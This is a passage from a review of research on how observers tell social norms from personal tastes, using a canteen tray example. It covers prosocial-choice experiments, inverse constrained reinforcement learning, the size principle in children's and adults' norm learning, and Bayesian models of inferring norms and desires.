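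People's explanations of their own behaviour are also evidence, since "you have to" suggests a rule and "I like to" suggests a taste. But the reasons people give vary with the question. *Why be moral?* (2015) examined the reasons that children from kindergarten to the sixth grade gave for moral behaviour, which included rules, self-interest and concern for others. The mix depended on the children's age and on whether the situation involved helping someone or doing something antisocial. Leibo and colleagues argue that many norms are implicit, so people enforce them consistently but struggle to say why. People also publicly praise rules that they would privately be glad to drop.

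Emotions could help distinguish a rule from a taste when people's words don't. A diner who looks pleased while taking a tray to the rack is probably not just avoiding a rebuke, and one who looks guilty after leaving a tray probably thinks leaving it was wrong. But people can also take pride in following a rule, and feel guilty about letting down a friend when no general rule exists.

### Measuring the norm separately

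Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people what the norm is and then observing what they do. Lugrin and colleagues did this in four experiments with 575 participants. They studied prosocial choices, which benefit someone else, in a game where Player A chose between a bonus for themselves and points for Player B. In some rounds, taking the bonus wiped out Player B's points. In others, a lottery had already destroyed those points, and Player A could restore them by giving up the bonus. The researchers designed the game so that neither sanctions nor reputation could affect the choice.

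In the first experiment, 75 participants rated how appropriate each choice was. They earned more if they matched the answers most others gave, so they had a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave prosocial choices an average of 0.82 and selfish ones 0.26. In the second experiment, 70 new participants played the game for real money and made the prosocial choice only 33% of the time. Some never made it, and others always did.

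On average, participants were less selfish in situations where other participants judged selfishness more harshly, and the judgments accounted for 77% of the variation between situations. In the third experiment, 72 participants both judged and chose, and the researchers found no significant link between a person's own judgments and choices. In the larger fourth experiment, the link was significant but still weak. Most people agreed about the norm but differed in how much they acted on it, which is what the joint model assumes when it combines one shared norm with many individual rewards. An observer who saw only the averages might miss these differences and conclude that people in the game simply do what the norm requires.

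To separate the motives behind the choices, the researchers varied how many points each player had and how large the bonus was. Their model gives the advantage of the prosocial choice as

ΔU = bias + γ·[μ·min(p_A, p_B) + (1 − μ)·(p_B − b)] − (1 − γ)·b

where p_A and p_B are the players' points and b is the bonus. The bias is a general leaning towards or against prosocial choices that doesn't depend on the stakes. The weight γ measures how much Player A cares about prosocial outcomes as opposed to the bonus. The weight μ divides that concern between protecting the worse-off player and increasing the total number of points. A further factor, left out here, discounts the bonus when taking it means actively destroying points.

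Researchers can distinguish these motives by varying the payoffs. If Player A has 6 points, Player B has 3 and the bonus is 5, taking the bonus produces the larger total but leaves Player B with nothing. Participants who care mainly about efficiency will take it, while those who care mainly about avoiding harm will not. The researchers used such choices to sort participants into four types. About 20% were selfish whatever the stakes, 25% were generous until the bonus became large, 39% maximised the total, and 16% tried to avoid harming the other player. All four types gave similar judgments about what was appropriate.

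The bias term could still reflect either a taste or a rule, since someone who spares Player B at any stakes may like doing so or feel obliged to. The fourth experiment addresses this question more directly because it changed the norm. Each of its 358 participants guessed how earlier participants had chosen or judged, then saw the true answers. The researchers selected those answers to show mostly prosocial choices, mostly selfish choices, strict judgments or lenient judgments.

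Prosocial choices rose by 6.5% after participants saw generous behaviour and by 5.4% after they saw strict judgments. They fell by 10.7% after selfish behaviour, but by only 2.8% after lenient judgments. Lugrin and colleagues found that the types of participant changed their choices by different amounts, even though they revised their judgments in similar ways. Participants who were selfish at any stakes did not change their choices in any of the four conditions. Among those who most wanted to avoid harm, prosocial choices fell by 19.1% after they saw selfish behaviour.

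About 73% of participants remained the same type afterwards, which supports treating norms as something that can change while people's motives stay mostly the same. It doesn't show that only the norm changed, because seeing others be selfish may also have made people want the money more. The fitted motives did shift, and in different ways for different types. The game is also far from everyday life. *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs* (2025) raises the concern that earlier studies of helping relied on artificial, repetitive scenarios, which also applies to a game that participants play hundreds of times.

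### Rewarding paths that nobody takes

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they try to learn a rule from demonstrations, meaning recordings of agents who already follow it. Scobee and Sastry's early method, which treats the reward as known, shows how much a rewarding path that nobody takes can reveal. Under their version of softmax choice, the probability of a path is

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

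where Z adds up exp(R) over every path that is allowed, and R includes the factor β. A constraint removes paths from Z without changing the reward of the paths that agents took, so it makes those paths more probable. If agents without the constraint would have taken the forbidden paths with total probability p, the constraint multiplies the likelihood of N demonstrations by (1 / (1 − p))^N.

Avoidance is stronger evidence of a ban when more agents would otherwise have done the banned thing. If 40% of unconstrained agents would cross a certain square and ten agents in a row walk around it, those observations are about 165 times as likely with a ban on the square as without one. If only 1% would have crossed it, they are only 1.1 times as likely. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, the method did not detect a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right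 and agents had almost no reason to make that move.

Maximising likelihood alone would mean forbidding everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time and stopping when the next would improve the fit too little. They tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. It correctly inferred the obstacle but also inferred three constraints that did not exist.

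They had first estimated what walkers prefer from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, which is equivalent to visiting the canteen without a rule. They could then hold those preferences fixed and attribute the change in behaviour to the constraint. The method can't correct a wrong estimate, however. If walkers avoided a patch of floor because they disliked its colour, and the estimate missed this, the method would record a prohibition. It also assumes that people are roughly rational, but they may fail to take a good path because they haven't noticed it.

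### Does a learned rule carry over better than a learned penalty?

Later methods learn how costly an action is and how heavily to weigh that cost, in effect estimating v and c separately. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the separation is often unnecessary. If the learner can choose any scale for the cost, it can absorb the weight c into v and estimate the product directly. Learning a constraint then becomes ordinary reward learning, in which the learned cost corrects a known reward.

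Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler approach on five simulated robots that had to avoid certain areas. With some additions to stabilise learning, it earned more reward on average than a standard constraint-learning method and broke the constraint less often. The results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different learning algorithms. The researchers therefore do not claim that the simpler approach is always better.

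Even when the two approaches explain the demonstrations equally well, they can lead to different behaviour in a new task. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An expert chooses a safe path worth 1 over a path worth 2 that passes through a forbidden spot. A penalty of 1.5 on that spot explains the choice, because it reduces the value of the forbidden path to 0.5. In the new task, the forbidden path is worth 2.5 before the penalty and the safe one 0.5. With the same penalty, the forbidden path is still worth 1, so the learner takes it. A learner that had ruled out the spot altogether would take the safe path.

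Yue and colleagues prove that a hard constraint still keeps a learner out of any region that is off limits in both tasks, and give conditions under which a fixed penalty fails. They also ran both methods in four small grid worlds, then made reaching the goal more rewarding and movement less predictable. Learners with the old penalty started breaking the constraint, while those with a learned constraint did not. Learning a constraint also requires more data, with a theoretical bound on the number of samples that is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ now stands for how much the learner values the next step relative to the present one. At γ = 0.9, the factor is 100.

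Hugessen and colleagues argue that their method transfers to new tasks without loss. They would reuse the learned cost as a constraint and recalculate its weight for the new rewards. In the example, doubling the penalty to 3 would make the forbidden path worth −0.5, and the learner would avoid it. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' result, which is about a penalty that keeps its original size. But the learner has to decide that the cost marks something to avoid whatever the reward, and the demonstrations fit a fixed penalty just as well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses a similar conversion from a learned reward to a constraint and doubts that it would be simpler than learning the constraint directly.

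A hard constraint is often the wrong choice for social norms, because people sometimes break them. Yue and colleagues' guarantee also no longer holds for soft constraints, which allow a limited amount of violation, although they find that a learned cost still withstands changes in reward better than a fixed correction does. In a canteen with the same rule but a much longer walk, a fixed penalty predicts more abandoned trays. Recalculating the weight would be like assuming that the staff scold people more until they comply. The right prediction depends on how the community enforces its rule, which may not be clear from watching the first canteen.

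### Norms that become tastes

One objection to distinguishing norms from tastes is that people can come to like what a rule requires. Someone who grew up returning trays may feel uncomfortable leaving one anywhere. Lugrin and colleagues describe such internalised norms as moral values that people follow automatically, and count them among intrinsic motives. If most diners have internalised the rule, the question of whether they act from a norm or a taste seems to have no answer.

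A visitor who wants to predict what these diners will do in another canteen should treat an internalised norm as a taste, because the diners will still follow it there. But to decide what to do with their own tray, the visitor needs to know whether a rule applies in this canteen, which can't be inferred from the diners' tastes.

Observing the second canteen can then mislead the visitor about whether the first has a rule. Suppose the first canteen does have a rule, which has led 90% of diners to like returning trays. In the second canteen, 82% will return theirs. The visitor will rightly conclude that these people like doing so, but may wrongly conclude that the first canteen has no rule. A rebuke in the first canteen would be better evidence, as would the behaviour of newcomers who haven't had time to acquire the taste. The version of the joint model in which the norm changes what people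 want allows for this.

### Tastes that come from norms

Leibo and colleagues raise a more radical objection. In their theory, people choose by completing patterns learned from their culture, much as a language model continues a text, rather than by maximising a reward. They do this by answering a question like "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Tastes emerge from this process through experience and social interaction. A model that starts with individual rewards and then adds a norm would therefore separate tastes from norms when both come from the same process.

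The theory allows that incentives affect people, but Leibo and colleagues claim that pattern completion can explain the same effects more simply, without a researcher having to specify what everyone wants. They point out that behaviour in rational choice models can depend heavily on small differences in the assumed rewards, which researchers usually have too little evidence to determine. The trade-off between m and c is a clear example. Many pairs of values fit the data from one canteen, so a researcher who reports one pair has chosen it partly by assumption.

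But two causes with a common origin can still have different effects. A taste for tidy tables and a rule about trays may both come from the same culture, yet a diner who leaves the canteen keeps the taste, while the rule no longer applies. The facts that Leibo and colleagues aim to explain include that norms vary between situations, roles and cultures, and that sanctions maintain them. An observer can use those differences to tell a norm from a taste. Even the question that people supposedly ask themselves mentions both the person and the situation. A pattern-completing observer who has seen only one canteen would also have to guess which parts of the pattern carry over to the next.

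Their claim to greater simplicity is hard to assess. The theory needs no list of rewards, but it assumes something like a trained language model in each person's head, which already contains a great deal of culture. The joint model in the canteen has only a few numbers and doesn't explain where they come from. There is good reason to prefer the theory of appropriateness for explaining how tastes form, but it may not be needed to predict Wednesday's trays.

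The objection is more damaging to how the joint model adds its parts together. The model uses one violation term v(a) for everyone in the room, which is too simple if what is appropriate depends on who a person is. A rule may bind guests but not staff, or adults but not children. Making the term depend on the person's role would fix this, but it would also multiply the number of possible rules, and the observer would need to see people in each role before pooling could help.

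## Experiments on learning a new rule from few examples

A canteen rule might apply to guests but not staff, or forbid leaving trays behind but not newspapers. A newcomer has to work out what the rule covers and whom it applies to, because people seldom explain this or list the exceptions. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of parents' conversations with young children in which explicit moral instruction was rare and usually took the form of "no!" or "don't!". Yet children as young as three have a subtle grasp of rules and can learn one from a single occasion.

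### Narrow rules and wide rules

Suppose the visitor to the canteen sees staff rebuke three diners, who left a tray, a cup and a plate on the table. The visitor is considering two rules. The narrow rule forbids leaving tableware and covers four kinds of act: leaving a tray, a cup, a plate or cutlery. The wide rule forbids leaving anything and covers twelve kinds, including leaving a newspaper or a coat. Both rules forbid what the three diners did, but if the wide rule were in force, it would be a coincidence that all three rebukes were about tableware.

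The size principle measures how big a coincidence this is. The set of acts that a rule forbids is its extension. If every example is a random draw from the extension, each kind of act in it has a probability of 1/size, and n independent examples have the likelihood

P(examples | rule) = (1 / size)ⁿ

provided that the rule forbids all of them. If it doesn't, the likelihood is zero. Here the narrow rule has a likelihood of (1/4)³, or 1/64, and the wide rule has (1/12)³, or 1/1,728. The three rebukes therefore favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1. A visitor who thought the two rules equally likely beforehand is now 96% sure of the narrow one. One rebuke would have favoured it by only 3 to 1, and a fourth about tableware would raise the odds to 81 to 1. A single rebuke for leaving a newspaper would rule it out.

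Partington, Nichols and Kushnir explain the principle with dice in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (2020). Someone rolls a die eight times and never gets more than 4. A ten-sided die could produce these rolls, but a four-sided die is about 1,500 times as likely to do so. In the same way, a learner can infer from examples alone that a rule doesn't cover newspapers.

On its own, the size principle favours rules that are too narrow. The smallest rule that fits the three rebukes forbids leaving a tray, a cup or a plate but allows leaving cutlery. It covers three kinds of act instead of four, so the rebukes are (4/3)³, or about 2.4, times as likely under it as under the tableware rule. Xu and Tenenbaum pointed out, in work on word learning, that a learner who gave every logically possible hypothesis the same prior would never generalise beyond the examples.

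A prior that favours simple rules solves this problem. The visitor can state the tableware rule with one familiar category, while the odd rule needs a list of three items. If each extra item makes a rule ten times less likely before any rebukes, the odd rule starts out 100 times less likely than the tableware rule and is still about 42 times less likely after the three rebukes. Three examples are enough because the visitor already has categories such as tableware, which leave only a few rules worth considering.

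### Where the examples come from

The size principle assumes that the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids, and Partington and colleagues state this assumption in their model. It roughly holds when staff rebuke any offence they come across, but not when a visitor learns the rule by asking questions. If the visitor asks whether it is all right to leave a tray, then a cup, then a plate, and is told "no" each time, the odds between the two rules stay the same because both predicted exactly those answers.

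The assumption also fails if the member of staff who rebukes people is only responsible for the dishes and ignores everything else. All the rebukes would then be about tableware, whichever rule was in force. If w is the probability that the examples come from such a one-sided source, n examples favour the narrow rule by

1 / [(1 − w)·(1/3)ⁿ + w]

With w at 10%, three rebukes favour the narrow rule by 7.5 to 1 instead of 27 to 1, and further rebukes can never raise the odds above 10 to 1. With w at 50%, the odds always stay below 2 to 1. A visitor who doubts the source even slightly therefore learns much less from each extra example.

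### Acts and omissions

Many rules are about outcomes, such as someone getting hurt. An act-based rule forbids causing the outcome, while an outcome-based rule also forbids letting it happen. Everything that breaks the act-based rule also breaks the outcome-based one, so the act-based rule is narrower. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues use the size principle to explain why people draw such distinctions. They offer this as an alternative to explanations based on emotion or an inborn moral grammar.

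The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged new cases. When every example was of someone doing something that caused an outcome, participants extended the rule to similar cases with other actions and outcomes, but not to cases where someone had merely failed to prevent an outcome. They applied the rule to such omissions only if some of the examples were omissions. For example, a canteen visitor who reasoned this way after seeing diners rebuked for leaving their own trays would not feel obliged to clear away a stranger's.

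*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough for participants to favour an act-based rule. The size principle alone does not easily explain this, because if the outcome-based rule covers twice as many cases, one example favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1. Participants probably expected an act-based rule before seeing any examples.

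Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation. Most of the rules that people meet are act-based, so they form what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, here a general belief about what rules tend to be like. For example, someone who has learned ten rules, nine of them act-based, might start at 9 to 1 in favour of the next one being act-based too, and a single example would then raise this to 18 to 1. An innate expectation could produce the same judgments, but only a learned one should reverse in people who have mostly met outcome-based rules.

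Nichols developed the theory in his book *Rational Rules*. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, objects that wide rules, which also cover omissions, are very common. People wrong each other by leaving debts unpaid, emails unanswered and dishes unwashed. The size principle can accommodate these rules, since one rebuke for an omission excludes the act-based version, but learners must encounter such a rebuke. May also points out that the theory is mostly about what children hear from their elders, so it explains less about how adults change their minds. He argues that many Americans came to accept gay people because they already loved a gay relative or friend and noticed that this was inconsistent with condemning other gay people.

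The blog post raises a different objection, which is that people can also consider what a rule is for when they generalise from examples. It accepts that they should generalise cautiously when the rule is arbitrary. If the canteen's rule exists to free tables for the next diners, a coat on a chair defeats its purpose as much as a tray does. A visitor who realises this could infer the wide rule from three rebukes about tableware. The joint model can represent this as a higher prior for rules that serve a plausible purpose, but the size principle does not explain where people get their ideas about purposes.

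### One group or everyone

Partington and colleagues tested whether people use the size principle to work out who a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers from the same group and labelled each as breaking a rule. Participants judged whether the rule also applied to another ribbon-wearer from that group, to one from the other group, and to a visitor called a Zorg. Participants then repeated the task with hats.

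The researchers varied how many islanders belonged to the rule-breakers' group. If the rule binds everyone, four random rule-breakers would all come from that group 0.16% of the time when it is 20% of the population, and about 41% of the time when it is 80%. The smaller the group, therefore, the more confident the examples should make people that the rule applies only to it. The two groups wore ribbons equally often in every condition, so a learner who inferred rules only from what each group usually does would have no reason to answer differently from one condition to another.

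| Share of islanders in the rule-breakers' group | How strongly four examples favour a one-group rule | Judgments extending the rule to the other group, as predicted from even priors | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | no preference | 50% | 71% | not tested |

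As the model predicted, adults extended the rule to the Zorg more often as the rule-breakers' group grew. The rate rose from 42% to 72%. But they extended the rule to outsiders far more often than the model predicted. The researchers conclude that people start out expecting rules to apply to everyone.

No single prior of this kind explains the adults' answers. If the percentages reflect how confident people were, adults in the 20% condition must have started with odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of a rule for everyone, and those in the 80% condition with odds of only about 2 to 1. Participants may have differed widely in their priors, which would make the average less sensitive to group size.

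Participants may also have doubted that the video was a random sample. Suppose they had no bias towards wide rules but thought there was a 39% chance that the video would show only that group whatever the rule was. The model would predict 28%, 30% and 39% in the first three conditions, which is much closer to the observed 28%, 39% and 48%. The experiment did not vary participants' beliefs about how the examples had come about, so it can't separate a preference for wide rules from distrust of the sample.

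The study also does not show how people distinguish a rule from a preference. The researchers told participants that the island had rules, so they did not have to consider whether Glerks simply dislike ribbons. The researchers' 2020 paper reports the same adult experiment, so it is not an independent replication.

Agreement is another cue to a rule's scope. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report experiments in which people used consensus about a moral claim to judge whether it was true for everyone. May explains the reasoning with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month. The child can conclude that each claim is true in its own hemisphere. Similarly, a visitor who finds that people disagree about whether diners must return their trays may conclude that the rule holds only in some canteens.

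### Newcomers who have learned different rules

Newcomers often have to deal with people who learned a different rule. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, studied this with 674 pairs of participants. In each round, both partners chose a space in a virtual car park without seeing each other's choice. Each space had a colour and a price. Choosing the same space was expensive, while choosing different spaces of the same colour earned both partners a discount. Earlier pairs had talked to each other and invented ways of coordinating. The researchers picked three of these and taught each newcomer one as a norm. Under one norm, the partners took the two cheapest spaces of a matching colour and alternated who got the cheaper one.

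The experiment provides little evidence about how people infer a norm from behaviour, because newcomers read a description of their norm before they started. The researchers also excluded newcomers who correctly predicted the original pair's choices in fewer than six of eight rounds. The results mainly show whether people keep to a norm they already know.

The pairs whose members had learned different norms are closer to the visitor's situation, since after every round each partner saw what the other had chosen. Only 11% of these pairs ended up using either partner's norm when they couldn't talk, compared with 52% when they could chat for up to five minutes halfway through. Watching a partner's choices was apparently a poor way to learn a complicated norm. But even among pairs who had learned the same norm, only 24% used it successfully without talking, so part of the difficulty must have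 been in carrying it out.

Some pairs with different norms found simpler ways to coordinate, for example no longer taking turns. Among pairs who couldn't talk but still did well, 38% had simplified in this way. Learners with a prior for simple rules might behave like this, but so might people who understood the complicated norm and found it too much trouble.

### What children infer from choices and violations

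Children use similar statistical reasoning to learn what people like. Partington and colleagues describe studies by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) in which someone took a blue flower from a box that held some blue flowers but mostly red circles. Three- and four-year-olds could infer that the person preferred blue flowers. The other objects in the box matter because they determine how likely someone choosing at random would be to take the same things. If a fifth of the objects are blue flowers, a person choosing at random will take three of them in a row less than 1% of the time. Taking three from a box that holds only blue flowers reveals no preference.

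Diesendruck and colleagues (2015) asked when children infer a shared preference from a choice, and not just a personal one. Sampling affected these inferences too, and Partington and colleagues cite the study as one of several that found such effects in children as young as three and a half. In general, though, children treat preferences as personal. When they see one person follow a convention, they expect other group members to follow it, but they don't expect others to share that person's tastes. The joint model makes the same assumption.

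Younger children are less likely to use statistics to work out whom a rule applies to. Partington and colleagues ran the island experiment over video calls with 120 children aged five to eight, using only the 20% and 80% conditions. Seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much like adults, applying the rule only to the rule-breakers' group in 33% of trials when that group was small and 18% when it was large. Group size did not affect five- and six-year-olds in the way the model predicts. They applied the rule only to the rule-breakers' group in 4 of 47 trials when it was small and 7 of 45 when it was large. In most trials they applied the rule to everyone, including the Zorg.

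This age difference rests on a small sample, with 60 children in each age group split between two conditions. The researchers also left out 22% of trials because the child did not apply the rule even to the group whose members had broken it. When they asked the children to state the rule, even the younger ones who gave a clear answer were somewhat sensitive to group size. Riggs (2019) had earlier found that children aged three to seven drew sensible conclusions about whether a norm that held for a whole country also held for one of its cities. Younger children may therefore understand that rules have a limited scope but find it hard to use this understanding when judging individual cases.

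Children of the same age also seem to find it difficult to learn rules that depend on someone's role. In *Institutional Actors*, Noyes, Keil and Dunham told children about an island where people with a certain job decide how to punish rule-breakers. The islanders then gave the job to someone else. Four- and five-year-olds thought the people who used to have the job could still decide punishments, while eight- and nine-year-olds understood that this power depended on the community's recognition. A younger child in the canteen might similarly fail to see that a rule for staff does not apply to guests.

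### When children see a rule that isn't there

Someone's reaction to a violation is the most direct cue to a rule. Young children react to violations themselves, and Noyes and colleagues cite studies in which they protested when someone broke the conventions of a game or of pretend play. Children also infer rules from much weaker evidence. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds inferred a norm from a single deliberate act.

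Children have good reason to pay attention to whether an act is deliberate, because an accident gives no evidence about people's reasons for acting. Treating one deliberate act as proof of a norm is harder to justify. In the earlier canteen example, a single returned tray made a rule only slightly more likely than not, even assuming that few people like returning trays.

Children also turn descriptions of what a group does into rules. In studies by Roberts and colleagues, which Partington and colleagues summarise, children aged three to twelve heard that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks eat another. Although nobody had mentioned a rule, most of the children said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries, and the younger ones were especially likely to say so. Roberts and colleagues suggest that just noticing a regularity in a group leads children, more or less automatically,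 to disapprove of members who depart from it.

The wording may explain part of this. An adult who tells a child "we don't eat with our fingers" is stating a rule as a description, and children may have learned to hear general statements about groups as rules. The wording could also explain why children in Roberts's studies thought each group had its own rule, while those on Partington's island tended to apply one rule to everybody. "Hibbles eat red berries" names a group, but "This is against the rule", said about one islander, leaves unclear who has to follow the rule.

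Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021), in *Is children's norm learning rational?*, question whether results like these show a bias. They argue that earlier researchers should have compared children's answers with what the evidence supported rather than with random guessing. In their meta-analysis, which covered 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, children's judgments responded appropriately to the evidence. But children can respond to evidence in the right direction and still start out too ready to believe in rules. The five- to eight-year-olds on the island extended the rule to the other group about half the time even when the model gave this a probability below 1%.

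The joint model suggests another reason why children see too many rules. If they assume that tastes are personal, they will doubt that a whole group happens to like the same thing and infer a rule instead. They will then take each new person who shares the taste as further evidence of the rule, like the canteen visitor who never considered that returning trays might be a popular taste.

Artificial learners can also acquire rules that nobody holds. A learner who wrongly believes something is forbidden may keep that belief for a long time, because avoiding the act prevents them from discovering the mistake. For example, a child who never eats the other group's berries doesn't find out that nobody would have minded.

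## Experiments on norms and wants in everyday stories

Tan and Ong gave 200 adults in the United States two everyday stories, one about a tray and one about litter, and asked how likely it was that a norm existed and what each character wanted. Unlike the participants in the island experiment, these adults didn't know whether a rule existed.

### Two stories and five models

Each story has an actor, who can comply with a possible norm, and a judge, who can enforce it. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, who has been watching without Bailey's knowledge, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the second, Avery drops some crumpled paper while walking along a city street. Darcy sees this and can ask Avery to pick it up.

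The first norm, if it exists, is an obligation, and the second is a prohibition. Tan and Ong used one of each because people often judge acts and omissions differently. They also chose norms that are common but not universal, hoping participants would have room to change their minds.

Three of Tan and Ong's models are the versions described earlier. In the full model, a norm affects both desires and actions. In the separate-desires model it affects only actions, and in the mediated model it affects only desires. They also tested two reduced models. The desire-only model has no norm, so it is a reward-only model, and the norm-only model has no desires.

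The three complete models can lead to different conclusions from the same act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer is 80% sure there is a norm against littering. The norm lowers the share of people who want to drop their paper from 60% to 30%. It also lowers the chance of dropping it from 90% to 50% for people who want to, and from 20% to 10% for people who don't. Then Avery drops the paper. In the full model, the observer's belief in the norm falls to 59%, because the norm would have made littering less likely in both ways. The separate-desires model leaves out the norm's effect on wants, so the belief falls only to 68%. The mediated model leaves out the norm's direct effect on actions, and the belief falls to 72%.

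### How some participants' ratings predicted others' inferences

Tan and Ong took the numbers for their models from participants' ratings. For each story, they randomly divided the participants into five groups. The first group, of about 50, rated how likely the norm was to exist and how likely each character was to want a given outcome, both in general and supposing that the norm did or didn't exist. The second group, of about 25, rated how likely each action was given what the character wanted. The third, also of about 25, rated it given whether the norm existed, and the fourth, of about 50, rated it given both.

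Each model uses these ratings to calculate, by Bayes' rule, what an observer should infer from an action. The fifth group, of 49 people for the trays and 51 for the littering, made these inferences themselves, such as judging how likely the norm was if they saw Casey ask Bailey to return the tray. Tan and Ong compared the group's average answers with each model's predictions. The fifth group's answers weren't used to set the models' numbers, so no model could score well just by being fitted to them.

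| Model | What the norm affects | Correlation for trays | Correlation for littering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Separate desires | Actions only | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Mediated | Desires only | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desire-only | The model has no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm-only | Actions, with no desires in the model | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, participants thought the norm was less likely to exist after the actor broke it, and more likely again if the judge then objected. They combined evidence from two people in different roles, as the visitor in the canteen did after the rebuke.

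The first four groups' ratings already count against two of the models. Participants expected the characters' desires to depend on whether the norm existed, which the separate-desires model rules out. They also expected a character with the same desire to act differently when there was a norm, which the mediated model rules out. Tan and Ong therefore favour the full model.

The fifth group's inferences support that choice for littering but not for trays. In the tray story, the best fits came from the two models that the ratings had counted against. In the littering story, the mediated model left belief in the norm too high after Avery dropped the paper and after Darcy said nothing, much as in the invented example. Tan and Ong suggest that the models were easier to tell apart in the littering story because a prohibition usually stops people from doing something they want to do, so its direct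 effect on actions is easier to notice. The average scores across the two stories were 0.939 for the full model, 0.931 for the separate-desires model and 0.905 for the mediated model.

### How much the correlations can show

These differences are small given how little data there is. About 50 people made the inferences for each story, but their answers yield only about eight averages to compare with a model's predictions. If those averages were independent, a correlation of 0.944 from eight points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.72 to 0.99, which includes every model's score for the trays except the norm-only model's. A correlation also doesn't measure whether a model predicts the right size of change in belief, so a model that always predicted half the change people made could still score close to 1.

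In the tray story, the desire-only model scored as well as the full model, which is a bigger problem. Tan and Ong conclude that a model needs both norms and desires to predict people's inferences accurately, and describe the reduced models as worse. That is true for the littering story, where leaving out the norm lowered the score from 0.934 to 0.772, but not for the tray story.

The changes in belief are better evidence that a model needs a norm. A model without one doesn't represent belief in the norm, so it can't explain why participants' belief fell after the violation and recovered after the enforcement. But the researchers asked participants directly how likely the norm was, so even someone who would never have thought of a norm had to form an opinion about one. The experiment shows that people revise their beliefs about norms and wants sensibly when asked about both. It provides less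 evidence that they would consider both without being asked.

Many participants were also sure of the norm before the characters did anything. Tan and Ong point out that this made it harder to detect a rise in belief after someone complied, although a fall after a violation was easier to see. Most adults have heard that they shouldn't litter, so participants may have been recalling a norm rather than inferring one.

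Participants disagreed about how strongly norms affect people, and averages can hide such differences. Suppose half of them believed that norms work only by changing desires, and the other half believed that norms affect only actions. Their average ratings would show both effects, and the full model might fit those averages well without describing how any single participant thinks. Tan and Ong suggest that people may have different models in mind, and that this could explain the unclear result for the trays.

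The stories also leave two important parts of the joint model untested. Each story has only one actor, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people combine the behaviour of many strangers. The researchers also asked what the actor wanted after the actor's choice but not again after the judge's, so they could not see whether learning more about a norm changes people's view of someone's tastes, as explaining away predicts.

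### Unfamiliar groups and several actors

A stronger test would use a norm that nobody knows beforehand, show several people following or breaking it, and ask about both the norm and those people's desires. Tan and Ong recommend an "alien" setting for this reason. Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) have since run much of this test in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*. In three experiments with 32 participants each, participants watched animations of a group of five cartoon characters, some of whom followed a possible norm, such as moving in straight lines. They rated how likely the norm was before and after watching.

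The unfamiliar setting solved the problem of strong prior beliefs. Before seeing any behaviour, participants put the probability that the norm existed at about 50%. In the first experiment, where no character broke the norm, seeing one character follow it raised the average estimate above 50%, and each further one raised it more. In the second, the average estimate fell below 50% when a quarter of the characters shown followed the norm and the rest broke it, stayed close to 50% when half followed it, and rose when three-quarters or all did.

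The third experiment also asked about the characters' desires.

| Share of characters who followed the norm | Average probability of the norm | Average probability of the desire |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Belief in the norm changed almost three times as much as belief in the desire. Participants apparently treated agreement within the group mainly as evidence of a norm, but they also thought it made the desire more likely. This makes sense if they thought the whole group might share a taste.

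Duan and colleagues compared Tan and Ong's three complete models again and got a different ranking. The separate-desires model best predicted participants' judgments about the norm, scoring −20.3 on the researchers' measure of prediction error, where lower is better. The full model came second at −15.5. The mediated model scored −10.7, and its predictions were not reliably related to those judgments. The gap between the first two models is small for an experiment with 32 participants.

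The results of both studies may be right. People who have lived with a rule against littering for years could well have come to dislike litter, so it's reasonable to expect the norm to affect their desires. There is less reason to expect this when people have just encountered a rule about moving in straight lines. The mediated model came last in both the littering story and the animations, so the evidence against it is stronger than the evidence for either of the other two models.

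Duan and colleagues conclude that people infer norms independently of desires, which is a stronger conclusion than their best model supports. In that model, the norm and the desire are independent before anyone acts, but observing an action links them through explaining away.

They also tested whether participants were doing more than counting. A model that only tallied the characters' behaviour predicted judgments fairly well in the first two experiments, but not reliably once the researchers allowed for differences between conditions. The Bayesian model did only slightly better, as the 95% interval for its effect just included zero in both experiments. The paper gives identical figures for the tally model's initial performance in the two experiments, so one may be a copying error.

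The animations can't show how people would distinguish a norm from a preference the whole group shares. Nobody in them enforced the norm, and participants never saw the characters in a place where it didn't apply.

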